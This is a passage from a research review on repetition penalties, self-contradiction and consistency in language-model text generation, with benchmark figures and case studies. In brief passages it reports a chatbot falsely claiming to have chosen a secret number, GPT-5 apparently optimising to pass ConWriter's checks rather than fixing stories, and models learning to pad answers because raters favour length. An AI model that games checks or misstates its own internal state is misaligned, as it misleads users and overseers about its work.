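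The problem does not arise when researchers calculate perplexity on human writing, because the model being tested cannot change that text. With generative perplexity, it chooses the text itself. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) explains the difference by splitting the cross-entropy into two terms:

cross-entropy = entropy of the generator + divergence of the generator from the scorer

The entropy measures how varied the generator's texts are, and the divergence measures how much its probabilities differ from the scorer's. A generator identical to the scorer would have zero divergence, but its entropy would still add to its cross-entropy. It could get a better score by always writing the one text to which the scorer assigns the highest probability.

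Researchers often also measure unigram entropy, which is low when a text keeps using the same few words. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) notes that this catches extreme failures. But lowering the temperature can improve a model's perplexity with only a small loss of entropy, so better perplexity may reflect only a different temperature.

Unigram entropy can also miss a repeated passage. If a 500-word text repeated itself in full, every word would keep the same share of the total, so the entropy would not change. The perplexity would fall, and so appear to improve, because the copy is easy to predict. Guo and colleagues also report the n-gram repetition rate, which would detect the copy.

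These scores can also miss repetition between texts. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) shows that a generator could get the best possible perplexity for a required average entropy by repeating only two documents. *Open CDLM* (2026) shows that, when all texts have the same length, a generator limited to three texts can match the average scores of any larger collection. The individual texts need not be redundant, but averaging each text's scores cannot reveal that a model keeps producing the same ones.

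### Why a text has to repeat itself

Repetition helps connect the ideas in a text. A story has to keep using its characters' names, and a report has to use the same term for the same thing. Dou and colleagues point out that a text seems stuck if it keeps paraphrasing one idea, but loses coherence if it moves between ideas without connecting them.

A frequency penalty penalizes necessary repetition as much as any other kind. Suppose a model gives the surname "Johnson" a probability of 0.95 and a name that hasn't appeared yet 0.05, so the odds are 19 to 1. With α = 1, each earlier use of "Johnson" divides the odds by e, or about 2.7. After three uses, the probability of "Johnson" is 49%. After six it is less than 5%, although the model's prediction before the penalty has not changed. With α = 0.1, the same decline takes 60 uses, and the name of a novel's main character would soon appear that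 often.

Some programs limit this effect by counting only recent tokens. The default in llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, is the last 64. Other penalties work differently:

- A presence penalty subtracts the same amount however often a token has appeared.
- A multiplicative penalty divides a repeated token's score if it is positive and multiplies it if it is negative, which lowers the score in both cases.
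- N-gram blocking forbids the decoder from producing the same sequence of n tokens twice. With n = 3, a character called "Mary Ann Smith" could have her full name only once.

DRY penalizes a token only if it would extend a sequence that has already appeared, so a short name can usually recur freely. If the last n tokens match an earlier passage, and n is at least 2, the standard settings subtract this amount from the score of the token that came next in that passage:

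penalty = 0.8 × 1.75^(n − 2)

Long names can still be a problem. Suppose each word is one token and a report mentions "the Ministry of Health and Social Welfare" for the second time.

| Words already repeated | Next word | Penalty | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| the Ministry | of | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| the Ministry of | Health | 1.40 | 4.1 |
| the Ministry of Health | and | 2.45 | 12 |
| the Ministry of Health and | Social | 4.29 | 73 |
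| the Ministry of Health and Social | Welfare | 7.50 | 1,800 |

By the last word, even a model that is 99.9% certain of "Welfare" would write something else more often than not.

### What penalties cost

*Don't Repeat Yourself* presents evidence that DRY does less damage than other penalties. In 600 comparisons of texts by Qwen 2.5-7B, raters judged DRY better than no penalty at avoiding loops in 48% of cases and worse in 7%. They saw no clear difference between the two in fluency or formatting. They also much preferred DRY's formatting to that of a multiplicative penalty. Some said the multiplicative penalty "failed to use the correct speaker names", an error one would expect from a penalty that makes names less likely to recur. The raters did not judge coherence or consistency separately.

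On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Llama-3-70B was almost as accurate with DRY (92.0%) as without it (92.1%), while n-gram blocking reduced its accuracy by more than ten points. Chen and Wang found that DRY also reduced accuracy substantially when they tested smaller models and added a harder test, MATH-500.

| Model | Test | Accuracy without DRY | Accuracy with DRY | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
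| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 94.4% | 91.9% | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 83.0% | 68.8% | 14.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 83.4% | 78.3% | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 50.2% | 38.8% | 11.4 |

Mathematical working has to repeat the same expressions from line to line, and DRY makes this harder. Chen and Wang also let DRY compare the text with the last 4,096 tokens, while *Don't Repeat Yourself* used 1,024. With the shorter range, Qwen's loss on MATH-500 fell to 9.2 points, but Llama's result hardly changed. The range therefore explains only part of the difference between the two papers.

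The drop in accuracy seems to come from penalizing short matches, not from preventing loops as such. Chen and Wang replaced DRY's penalty with one that applies only when the preceding 24 tokens have already led to the same next token at least twice. Accuracy returned to within about a point of its original level, and none of the mathematical answers looped until they reached the length limit.

Exact copying suffered even more than accuracy. Chen and Wang gave the models tasks such as copying a sentence five times or repeating a chorus after each verse. DRY reduced Llama's success rate from 95% to 10% and Qwen's from 91% to 12%. When models using DRY had to copy a fixed note into every record of a table, they inserted extra spaces into later copies, which avoided an exact match.

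Penalizing repetition during training can do similar harm. *HAPO* (2025), a paper on training models to reason more briefly, tested subtracting the share of tokens in repeated three-token sequences from the reward. Accuracy fell by a further 5%, 8% and 9% on three mathematics tests. The answers also became shorter, so some of this loss may have come from leaving out steps. The paper suggests that the penalty was too strong.

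### From repeated words to repeated ideas

A penalty on repeated words may only change the form of redundancy. In *TokenSwift* (2025), which presents a method for generating very long texts faster, the model without a penalty began to repeat itself after about 5,000 tokens, mostly word for word. With a penalty, repetition started after about 60,000 tokens and mostly consisted of the same ideas in different words. This is a single example, but it shows how a penalty can improve an n-gram score more than it improves the text.

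Chen and Wang measured something similar in structured output by counting lines that were at least 90% similar to an earlier line. When they added their penalty on repeated passages to DRY, exact loops became rarer, but the share of Qwen3-4B's texts that had no loop and consisted mostly of near-copies rose from 8.9% to 12.2%. The share with either problem still fell from 21.1% to 14.4%, so the rise in near-copies offset less than half of the drop in loops. Their measure compares characters, so it would miss a thorough paraphrase.

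Penalties on words can also fail when a model repeats very long passages. In *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, models often repeated whole responses, and a frequency penalty did little to prevent this.

### Do penalties cause contradictions?

The drops in mathematics test scores measure reasoning accuracy, not document consistency. An answer can be wrong but consistent with the steps before it. Qwen got 85 MATH-500 problems right without DRY and wrong with it. For 58 of these, the answer reached the token limit, which can make it fail even if it doesn't contradict itself.

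Another of the failures is closer to self-contradiction. Qwen correctly worked out the expression (a + 5)(b + 2), but then gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer. DRY may well have caused this, because it penalizes copying an expression from the working into the answer, but one example is not enough to tell how often this happens. The raters' complaints about wrong speaker names also suggest that penalties can make a text inconsistent.

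No published experiment seems to have tested this directly by varying a repetition penalty and counting the contradictions in long texts. Researchers could have one model write stories of equal length from the same prompts, with and without a frequency penalty, and count the contradictions by type. If the penalty causes contradictions by discouraging necessary repetition, the model should get a character's name wrong more often the more times the name has already appeared. The penalty should have much less effect on details mentioned only once or twice.

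Penalties could also prevent some contradictions. GPT-3's advice about productivity nearly contradicted itself because the model kept rephrasing the same point, and a penalty that made it move on would have given it fewer chances to contradict itself. If a penalty caused some contradictions and prevented others, the total could stay the same, so the test would have to count each type separately.

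## What the two faults show about a model's internal consistency

A contradiction in a text can support the conclusion that one of the statements is false, and also the much stronger conclusion that the model itself is inconsistent. If a repetition penalty makes a model write the wrong surname, for example, the text contains a contradiction, but we learn little about the model from it.

### What follows from a conflict

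If two statements of fact conflict, at least one of them must be false, and a reader can know this without looking anything up.

When two statements conflict, logic alone doesn't show which one is false, or that the other is true. "Born in 1955" and "not born in 1955" are contradictories, so exactly one of them is true. "Born in 1955" and "born in 1960" are contraries, which can both be false. Most conflicts over dates, names and quantities are of this second kind. ChatGPT gave both years for William Freeman, who was born in 1957 according to the Wikipedia page that Mündler and colleagues checked. Deleting either sentence would have left a consistent text with the wrong year.

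### Drawing out contradictions with a second query

Mündler and colleagues define a self-contradiction as a pair of logically inconsistent sentences that one model generates from the same context. The context here is a prompt, so the two sentences need not appear in one document. In 2023, the researchers produced such pairs in four steps:

1. They asked a model for an encyclopedic description of a person, place or other subject.
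2. A small program extracted the facts from each sentence as triples, such as (He; was born; August 15, 1955).
3. The model received the subject's name, the sentences before this one and the triple without its last part. It had to write a sentence that filled the gap.
4. Annotators decided whether the new sentence contradicted the original.

The third step keeps the model on the same fact but lets it give a different answer. The researchers had each model describe each of 30 subjects three times.

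| Model | Sentences contradicted by a second answer | Contradictions that online text could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.7% | 27.5% |
| ChatGPT | 17.7% | 35.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 19.0% | 30.1% |
| Vicuna-13B | 22.9% | 20.5% |

These models are long outdated, but the last column shows why the method is useful. For about a third of ChatGPT's contradictions, the annotators could not find the answer on Wikipedia or elsewhere online. A program that checks facts against retrieved text would probably have missed those errors, but comparing the two sentences could reveal them.

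The 17.7% figure is the share of sentences in ChatGPT's descriptions for which a second query produced a conflicting answer, or about 1.7 sentences in an average description of 9.6. It therefore measures the model's consistency across queries, not how often a description contradicts itself. Dou and colleagues made a similar distinction when they noted that all of Scarecrow's self-contradictions occurred within single documents, and suggested also looking for contradictions between documents.

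A model has no single rate of self-contradiction, because the rate also depends on the prompt. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to continue the text from the same point, it contradicted only 5.1% of its original sentences, mostly because the new sentences were about something else. It contradicted 10.3% when asked to write and answer questions about each sentence, and 0.2% when asked to rephrase it.

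### Four explanations for a contradiction

When a document contains two contradictory statements, it is uncertain what they show about the model, because several different failures can produce the same pair of sentences.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The model lost track of the earlier statement | The conflict disappears when someone repeats the earlier statement just before the new sentence |
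| Random sampling picked an unlikely word | Most new versions of the sentence, sampled from the same context, agree with the earlier text |
| The training texts disagreed | In fresh conversations, the answers divide between the values found in those texts |
| The model had no settled belief | In fresh conversations, the answers scatter or change with the wording, and no disagreement in the training texts explains them |

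The first two tests examine what the model does with the document. The other two remove the document and test the model on the fact alone, which makes sense for facts about the real world but not for invented details in a story.

The explanations can also combine. A model with no settled belief about a person's birth year may guess one the first time it comes up, but the year is then in the context and the model only has to repeat it. To contradict itself in the same document, the model must also fail to use what it has already written.

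A fact firmly held in a model's memory can even cause a contradiction. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes three kinds of conflict in the information a model uses: between its memory and the context, between two parts of the context, and within its memory. Suppose the first chapter of a novel places the Eiffel Tower in Lyon, but the model puts it back in Paris in the fifth. The model's consistent memory of the tower's real location would have caused it to contradict the novel.

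### Losing track of the text

There is some evidence that earlier text loses influence although it remains in the context. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, gave Pythia and Qwen models two different prompts followed by the same human-written passage. Since the passage was identical, any difference in the models' internal activity had to come from the prompts. After t tokens of the passage, the difference was roughly proportional to

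t^(−α)

with α between about 0.55 and 0.7 in trained models. At α = 0.6, the difference falls to about a quarter each time the passage becomes ten times longer.

One reason is that attention is limited. If a model divided its attention equally among all tokens, a 20-token prompt would get 20% of it after 80 more tokens and 2% after 980. Xiang also biased the models' attention toward an instruction at the start. They followed the instruction better but also echoed it in their answers, so reducing one kind of inconsistency caused some repetition.

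This fading may matter less for contradictions than it seems to. The passages came from Wikipedia articles unrelated to the prompts, so the models did not need the prompts to process them. A model could go a thousand tokens without using a character's birthday and still retrieve it when the text reaches "She was born on".

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) examined failures in which the model did need the earlier text. The models had to follow a formatting rule while also doing another task. In 187 cases, a model did the task correctly but broke a rule that it had followed when there was no other task. In 55 of these, the largest group, the model followed the rule at first and dropped it when it moved on to the second task. In another 44, the model wrote a required ending too early and then continued. The failures are hard to explain by a lack of ability, because the models could follow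 each rule on its own. However, a model might keep track of formatting rules better or worse than it keeps track of facts in a story.

### Random sampling

Sampling alone can make a document inconsistent even if the model's prediction never changes. Suppose a model gives the right year a probability of 0.98 whenever it comes up. Under pure sampling, a text that mentions the year ten times has a chance of 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of getting it wrong at least once, which the reader sees as a contradiction.

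Random sampling doesn't explain most of the contradictions that Mündler and colleagues found. They varied the temperature for ChatGPT's original descriptions from 0 to 1 and generated the second sentences at temperature 0. The share of sentences that their program labelled contradictory stayed between 16.6% and 18.3%, and it was 17.4% when both temperatures were 0. That setting leaves practically no randomness, so the two sentences in each contradictory pair must have differed because their prompts did.

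This result may not carry over to contradictions within a story, where the model has its earlier answer in its input. Testing those would require resampling the conflicting sentence, perhaps a hundred times, with the same preceding text. If three of the new versions conflict with the earlier text, the original contradiction was probably due to chance in sampling, but if 80 do, the cause lies in the model's predictions.

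### Conflicting sources

A model trained on texts that disagree might reproduce both versions. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) tested the effects of such training. They wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people. For half of them, a second biography gave a different university or employer. They trained one copy of each of four models on all the biographies, and another copy on a set without the conflicting versions.

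They then estimated the entropy, or uncertainty, of each model's next-word prediction at each of its layers, the successive stages of its calculation. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, entropy fell steadily in both copies up to layer 40. After that, it continued toward 0 in the clean copy but rose toward 1 bit, the entropy of an even choice between two answers, in the conflicted copy. The other three models showed the same pattern.

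The experiment is good evidence that conflicting sources can leave a model without a settled answer, because the two copies differed only in their training texts. It doesn't show how many ordinary contradictions arise this way. Pham and colleagues also tried to change the models' answers by altering their internal activity, which worked much less well for conflicts about real people and events than for the invented ones.

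Two findings by Mündler and colleagues suggest that missing knowledge was often a bigger problem for ChatGPT than conflicting sources. In a second set of 100 subjects, it contradicted itself more about obscure subjects, which have fewer sources to disagree. In most of its contradictions, both answers were also wrong. When two sources disagree, one is often right, so two wrong answers look more like guesses, although two wrong sources would have the same effect.

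Giving the models relevant text from a search also reduced contradictions. On about 1,500 trivia questions, the share of ChatGPT's answers with a detected contradiction fell from 18.2% to 12.7%, and Llama 2's fell from 38.0% to 21.5%. The remaining contradictions often arose when the retrieved text did not contain the answer.

### When there is nothing to be consistent with

Guessing games isolate the case where a model has no settled belief, because the right answer is whatever the model has chosen. For *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models ten numbers or ten objects, told them to choose one in secret and had another model ask yes-or-no questions. After each turn, the researchers asked the model which item it had chosen, but only in a copy of the conversation, so the main game continued without this question.

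GPT-4o's answers in the games never visibly contradicted each other, but in the copies its secret number changed in 43% of turns and at least once in every game. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its number slightly less often, in 38% of turns, but 81% of its games contained a visible contradiction. (The paper's formula defines this last measure as the share of games without violations, but its discussion treats lower values as better.) From the transcripts alone, GPT-4o would seem far more stable than DeepSeek, even though its secret number changed slightly more often.

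Luo and colleagues describe this as drift in the model's internal belief, but the model may never have chosen a number to drift from. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gives an argument that supports this reading. If the same game is played many times at temperature 0, every run is identical. If the temperature is then raised only for the reply that reveals the number, the replies may range over all the numbers from 1 to 10. The runs were identical until that reply, so they can't already have held different numbers.

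*Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes the same thing in a classroom guessing game, where one history of questions and answers can end with the model giving either a lamp or a car as its object. Teachers who saw this asked how the model picks its object at the beginning, although it had not picked one. The paper contrasts the game with physics exercises that have only one solution, which the model reaches repeatedly. Whether a model has a settled answer therefore depends on the question.

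If a chatbot says it has picked a number but no number exists anywhere in the system, it has made a false claim about itself, as *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) points out. The remedy in all these games is to write the choice down where the model can read it. Luo and colleagues found that the targets shifted unless the choice was in the model's context.

A story resembles the game until the text states a detail. The model may not have fixed a character's age before the text first mentions it, but afterwards the age is on the page. The risk of contradiction is greatest when the text only hints at a detail. If one chapter implies that the heroine is old enough to remember a war and another implies that she is still at school, the model may never have fixed an age that fits both.

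### How consistent capable models are

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that models have some stable views on questions about the world, even though the games could suggest they have none. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each model answered 16 prompts per case, giving a probability for some and a decision for others.

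Several of the decisions were equivalent. Acting when the probability exceeds one third is the right policy if a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, and also if a winning bet gains two points and a losing bet loses one. A consistent model should act at the same probability in all three versions.

The researchers assumed that all of a model's answers about a case depended on one number, its degree of belief. They estimated this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, where chance would give 50%. Weaker models were less predictable, and their decisions changed with the wording of the prompt. For example, they often required a higher probability before acting if the prompt described the decision as a bet. Such effects were largely absent in the strongest model, GPT-5.6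 Terra.

In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models, one of them DeepSeek-V3.2, reason about each case five times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Two reports by the same model could therefore contradict each other because they followed different reasoning, even though each was consistent with itself. In such a case, it is misleading to ask what "the model" believes without saying which text it has just written.

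Consistency is also a matter of degree. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the probabilities models assign to related statements seldom obey the rules of probability exactly, but usually need only modest adjustments to do so. Even when a model supports two statements equally strongly, its other beliefs can reinforce one more than the other. A single contradiction may come from a statement that the model's other beliefs reinforce only weakly.

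None of these tests involved long texts, but they make it less plausible that a capable model contradicts itself in a report because it has no view on the matter, and more plausible that it lost track of what it had written or that its view changed as it wrote.

### Judging and writing by the same concept

A model could also be inconsistent in how it uses an idea, for example by calling a contract "binding" in one paragraph and applying a different standard for "binding" in the next. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested this by asking ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to write something that met a condition and then judge whether their own writing met it. They call the agreement between the two steps generator-evaluator consistency. Measuring it requires no answer key, because the test compares the model's judgment only with its own earlier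 work.

In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to give an example of something and list its true attributes. It gave the six-yard line in a soccer stadium, which it described as clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important. When asked to check this, it answered that the line did not have all of these attributes. In another test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers it.

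Since a model could agree with itself by chance, the researchers corrected the scores:

corrected score = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

After correction for chance, agreement of 90% on a yes-or-no question becomes a score of (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.8. Across all models, the score was 0.89 when they had to produce one valid example of a concept, but 0.60 when they had to list several. Part of this gap may arise because a longer list gives a model more examples to reject. Random variation explains little of the inconsistency. When the researchers repeated 200 tests five times each, on average 92% of a test's runs gave its most common result.

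The researchers compared each model's consistency score with how often it repeated mistakes from a collection that physicians had confirmed. After they accounted for medical knowledge, a score 0.1 higher was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake, so a high score was not a sign of reliability. The pattern did not hold within individual models, where the most consistent concepts were not the ones with the most mistakes. Because the comparison included only ten models, some other difference between them could explain the pattern.

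One possible explanation for the association is a tendency to say yes. A model that approves everything it has written would look consistent in many of these tests and would also approve incomplete medical advice. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their scores do not fully separate consistency from this tendency. The association became much weaker when they left out a test in which the model writes an answer with an incomplete explanation and then judges it.

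These results concern models rather than documents, but they affect the explanations above. If a model applies one standard when it writes and another when it checks, its later rejection of a sentence doesn't prove that it could already detect the problem when it wrote the sentence. This caution applies to the claims that models wrote and later rejected in the study by Tu and colleagues, and to the higher entropy in contradictory passages.

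### What redundancy could show

Repetition is weaker evidence of internal inconsistency than self-contradiction, because a repeated statement can be true both times. The inference also depends on why the model repeated itself. The cause may be a failure to track earlier text, a lack of new content, poor planning, or training on ratings that favor longer answers.

*On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) describes a model that wrote 18 coherent chapters, became ungrammatical in the next two and ended in a loop of phrases such as "greatly esteemed" in Chapter 21. The paper calls this "attention collapse" and suggests that the model lost track because it could no longer get enough information from its earlier output. The decline before the loop fits this explanation, but the loop itself is weaker evidence. A model has to use its recent words to copy them exactly, and self-reinforcement can keep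 a loop going without any loss of attention.

A model is more likely to lack content when the topic is narrow and the requested text is long. If it has learned four facts about a village and has to write 2,000 words, it must invent, digress or repeat itself. This is consistent with the finding that factual answers get worse as a model runs out of facts, although that study measured accuracy, not redundancy.

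Dou and colleagues conjecture that redundancy is "the shadow" of larger problems with narrative structure and discourse. On this view, a model keeps returning to what it has just said because it has no plan for what each paragraph should do. The conjecture is plausible, and it would explain why penalizing repeated words doesn't stop a model from repeating ideas. But the researchers did not test it, and their paragraphs of at most 145 tokens left little room for narrative structure.

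The last explanation is that a model learns in training to restate its points. This can happen if the people or models that rate answers prefer longer ones, as several AI judges did. The redundancy would then come from what training rewarded rather than from a failure to keep track or plan, so it would not be evidence of weak internal consistency.

Experiments could separate these causes by changing one condition at a time:

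- Show the model a list of the points it has already made. Less repetition would suggest that it had lost track of them.
- Give it more source material for the same length. This should help if it lacked content.
- Give it an outline that assigns each point to one section. This should help if it planned badly.
- Ask for half the length. If the repetition disappears and every distinct point remains, the model was probably padding.

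The results would need careful interpretation, because an outline can give a model new points as well as list its earlier ones, and a shorter text leaves less room for every kind of repetition. Still, if a list of earlier points made no difference and a request for brevity removed nearly all the repetition, it would be hard to argue that the model repeated itself because it lost track of what it had written.

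### Why a clean text proves little

Although contradictions are sometimes evidence that a model is inconsistent, their absence is only weak evidence that it is consistent, because a text can avoid both contradiction and repetition for other reasons.

A vague text can avoid contradicting itself because it makes few specific claims. "The library opened some time ago and has served many readers" can hardly conflict with anything that follows. Text too incoherent to make a clear claim, as GPT-2 Small's often was, can avoid contradiction for the same reason. Dou and colleagues proposed another label, "Generic", for passages in dialogue that are coherent and correct but offer no new information. Such passages may not repeat anything, so a measure of redundancy could miss them too.

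A short text passes a check for self-contradiction because it has few pairs of statements that could conflict. A text can also be entirely false without contradicting itself, for example if it gives the same wrong birth year for Freeman, 1955, every time.

Asking the model again might not expose that error. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied questions to which a model gave the same wrong answer in its greedy response and in 15 random samples. As models got larger, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but these self-consistent errors did not. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, a method that looks for disagreement between samples scored 0.88 at detecting Llama 3.1 8B's varying errors about science, but 0.46 at detecting its self-consistent ones.

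If this trend continues, contradictions will reveal a shrinking share of a model's errors. Suppose a small model gets 25 questions in 100 wrong and varies its answer on 20 of them, while a larger one gets 10 wrong and varies its answer on five. The larger model is more accurate, but repeated sampling can expose only half of its errors, compared with 80% for the smaller one. Comparing a model's answers with another model's is more useful for finding consistent errors, because different models tend to make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong.

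A clean report from a detector is even weaker evidence, because the detector may have missed something. Suppose 20 of 100 stories contain one contradiction each, and a detector finds 55% of them, as ConStory-Checker did with planted errors. If it raises no false alarms, it flags 11 stories and passes 89. Nine of those 89 contain a contradiction, so a clean report only lowers the chance of one from 20% to about 10%.

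## Whether removing the faults makes the text better

If contradiction and redundancy are signs of poor quality, removing them should make the text more informative or better to read, as well as lowering the error count. Researchers have tried repairing finished texts, checking a story while the model writes it, and training models to avoid the faults. Only some of them measured quality separately from the faults.

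### Repairing a finished text

Mündler and colleagues built a repair method on their test for contradictions. As in the test, the model writes a second answer for each fact in a description, and a judge model decides whether the two conflict. The repair then has three steps:

1. When the judge finds a contradiction, it rewrites the original sentence without the disputed information. It may not add anything new.
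2. The program goes through the whole text three times, because a rewritten sentence can still conflict with a second answer.
3. It deletes any sentence that the judge still considers contradictory.

The table shows the results when ChatGPT both wrote and repaired the descriptions. A sentence counts as informative if the second answers do not contradict it.

| Stage | Contradictions removed | Informative sentences, compared with the original | Rise in perplexity |
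|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 69.3% | 101.6% | 0.42 |
| Second round | 74.5% | 102.2% | 0.45 |
| Third round | 75.8% | 102.3% | 0.46 |
| After the final deletions | 89.5% | 100.8% | 0.44 |
| Deleting every flagged sentence at the start | 94.8% | 89.4% | 0.72 |

Most of the benefit came from the first round and the final deletions. The repairs hardly affected fluency as measured by perplexity, which averaged 5.72 for the original descriptions. Deleting every flagged sentence removed more contradictions but did more damage. On descriptions by the other three models, ChatGPT's repairs removed 76% to 85% of the contradictions.

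The sentence about William Freeman originally read "He was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States." The second answer gave 1960, so ChatGPT changed the sentence to "William T. Freeman was born in the United States." This removed the conflict and a false date, but the reader still doesn't learn that Freeman was born in 1957. The method could not have supplied the correct year, because its only source is the model's own answers. The original text contained only one of the two dates, so the repair made it more accurate and less specific but did not change its internal consistency.

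The informativeness measure does not reflect this loss. The original sentence about Freeman didn't count as informative because a second answer contradicted it, but the shorter sentence does. A text can therefore score above 100% after losing many of its details.

Some repairs also remove true statements. Vicuna-13B correctly wrote that the TV series *Black Mirror* began on Channel 4 in 2011 and later moved to Netflix. In its second answer, it wrongly wrote that the series began on Netflix, and the repaired sentence includes only the move to Netflix. About one in six of the contradictions that ChatGPT reported in its own descriptions was a false alarm, and each false alarm could lead to an unnecessary edit.

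The effect is easier to see in a whole text. ChatGPT's description of Thomas Chapais begins by calling him a Canadian lawyer, historian and politician, and gives his dates of birth and death. The repaired version begins with his birthplace and has neither date. It also describes him as a member of the Royal Society of Canada instead of its president. Someone who needs reliable facts may prefer this version, but it is a worse introduction to Chapais.

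### Checking each scene during writing

*ConWriter*, from August 2026, checks each scene before the model writes the next, to keep contradictions from spreading. It needs no training and can work with different models. Its fixed memory holds what should stay the same throughout the story, such as the premise, the rules of its world, the characters' attributes and the style. Its changing memory holds past events, the current state of people and objects, their relationships, the timeline and unresolved plot points.

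Suppose that in the next scene Ana gives Ben the key to the cellar. The system would proceed roughly as follows:

1. It retrieves the relevant parts of both memories, including the fact that Ana has the key.
2. It sets conditions for the scene. Ana must have the key beforehand, Ben must have it afterwards, and Ana must not use it once she has given it away.
3. The model drafts the scene with these conditions in its prompt, along with reminders of mistakes it often makes.
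4. The system checks the draft against the conditions and the memory. If Ana puts the key back in her pocket at the end, the second condition fails.
5. The model rewrites only the sentences that cause the conflict, and the system checks the scene again.
6. If the scene passes, the system adds it to the story and updates the changing memory. If it still fails after a limited number of attempts, the system rejects it.

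The system also estimates how uncertain the model was about each sentence, much as Li and colleagues proposed. High uncertainty leads to more checking but doesn't count as an error. When the model's probabilities are unavailable, the system makes a rough estimate from vocabulary and punctuation.

### What twenty stories can show

The test of *ConWriter* used 20 prompts from ConStory-Bench at each of three minimum lengths. At 3,000 words, the system lowered GPT-5's CED, the number of detected errors per 10,000 words, from 0.314 to 0.068. That is a 78% reduction, but it corresponds to a change from two errors to one.

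The number of errors follows from how the average works. One error in a story of w words adds 10,000/w to that story's CED, and a twentieth of that to the average:

- GPT-5 alone: two errors, in stories of about 3,140 and 3,230 words, add 0.159 and 0.155, for a total of 0.314.
- With the system: one error, in a story of about 7,320 words, adds 0.068.

If the last story had been 3,200 words long, its single error would have added 0.156. More than a third of the improvement therefore comes from the length of one story. A difference of one error could easily be due to chance.

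The results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash are stronger. At the 3,000-word minimum, its CED fell from 1.066 to 0.134, or from about ten errors to one. At 12,000 words, it went from about 16 errors to eight. The test also covered two other models, and CED fell or stayed at zero in all nine combinations of model and length, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

However, the system's checks cover much the same categories as the benchmark's detector, including timeline, characters, facts and style, so the improvement may be smaller for errors that neither covers. The system also greatly increases token use. For one set of stories, DeepSeek used about 63,000 tokens per story without it and 496,000 with it.

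GPT-5 could not reliably finish the longer stories with the system. After repeated corrections, it sometimes left the reported errors in place, or fixed them but no longer met the required length. The paper suggests that the model focused too much on passing the checks. The test had no separate score for quality, so it can't show whether the stories that passed were more enjoyable or better written.

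### When planning makes a story worse

Adding an outline and a memory does not always help. DOME, the system that *ConWriter* was compared with, revises its outline as it writes and stores facts in a network of people, objects and relationships. In the same 20-story test, it raised the CED of Qwen3.5-Plus at the 3,000-word minimum from 0.166 to 0.855, or from about one error to six. It also made each of the other two models worse at one length but better at others. *ConWriter* suggests that a loosely controlled plan can interfere with a model that already keeps track of a story well.

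Wan and Chen provide better evidence about quality because they scored it separately from contradictions. Their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote five criteria for each prompt and rated every story on them from 1 to 10. One criterion for a story told entirely in dialogue, for example, was whether it avoided narration. The same judge counted contradictions per 10,000 words in a separate step. The table gives results for stories of about 10,000 words, from 20 prompts for DOME and 100 for the other methods.

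| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: contradictions | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: quality | GPT-5.6 Luna: contradictions | GPT-5.6 Luna: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole story in one go | 9.3 | 8.71 | 8.0 | 9.23 |
| DOME | 16.8 | 4.87 | 11.4 | 6.95 |
| StoryWriter | 11.8 | 7.35 | 7.7 | 8.41 |
| Outline and running summary | 9.2 | 8.95 | 6.7 | 9.23 |
| NSTAgent | 6.4 | 9.00 | 6.8 | 9.26 |

StoryWriter divides the work among several model agents. NSTAgent, Wan and Chen's own system, keeps a structured record of the characters, past events and plot threads that still have to be resolved, and lets the model search and correct earlier chapters.

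DOME did badly on both contradictions and quality, but the two scores did not always change together. With StoryWriter, Luna's stories had slightly fewer contradictions than those it wrote in one go, but their quality was 0.8 points lower. The running summary reduced Luna's contradictions by about a sixth without changing quality. For DeepSeek, the summary improved quality by 0.24 points and left contradictions almost unchanged. NSTAgent then removed 30% of the remaining contradictions but raised quality by only 0.05 points.

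The benefit was larger in longer stories. At 100,000 words, NSTAgent's stories had fewer contradictions than those written with a running summary (39% fewer with DeepSeek and 23% fewer with Luna), and their quality was higher by 0.24 points with DeepSeek and 0.18 with Luna. Contradictions may do more harm in a novel than in a short story, but NSTAgent's record of unfinished plot lines could also have improved the stories in other ways.

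Repairs probably contributed little to these results. DeepSeek used the correction tool only 0.3 times per 10,000-word story on average, and Luna 0.1 times. Wan and Chen attribute the improvement mainly to the information the models had while writing.

Most of the quality scores were close to the top of the scale, which left little room for improvement. The judge may also have overlooked contradictions while rating something else. To isolate the effect of contradictions, researchers could correct them in finished stories, change nothing else, and have readers compare the two versions without knowing which was which. If readers liked both equally, the contradictions would have mattered less than you would expect from their number.

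### Training against repetition

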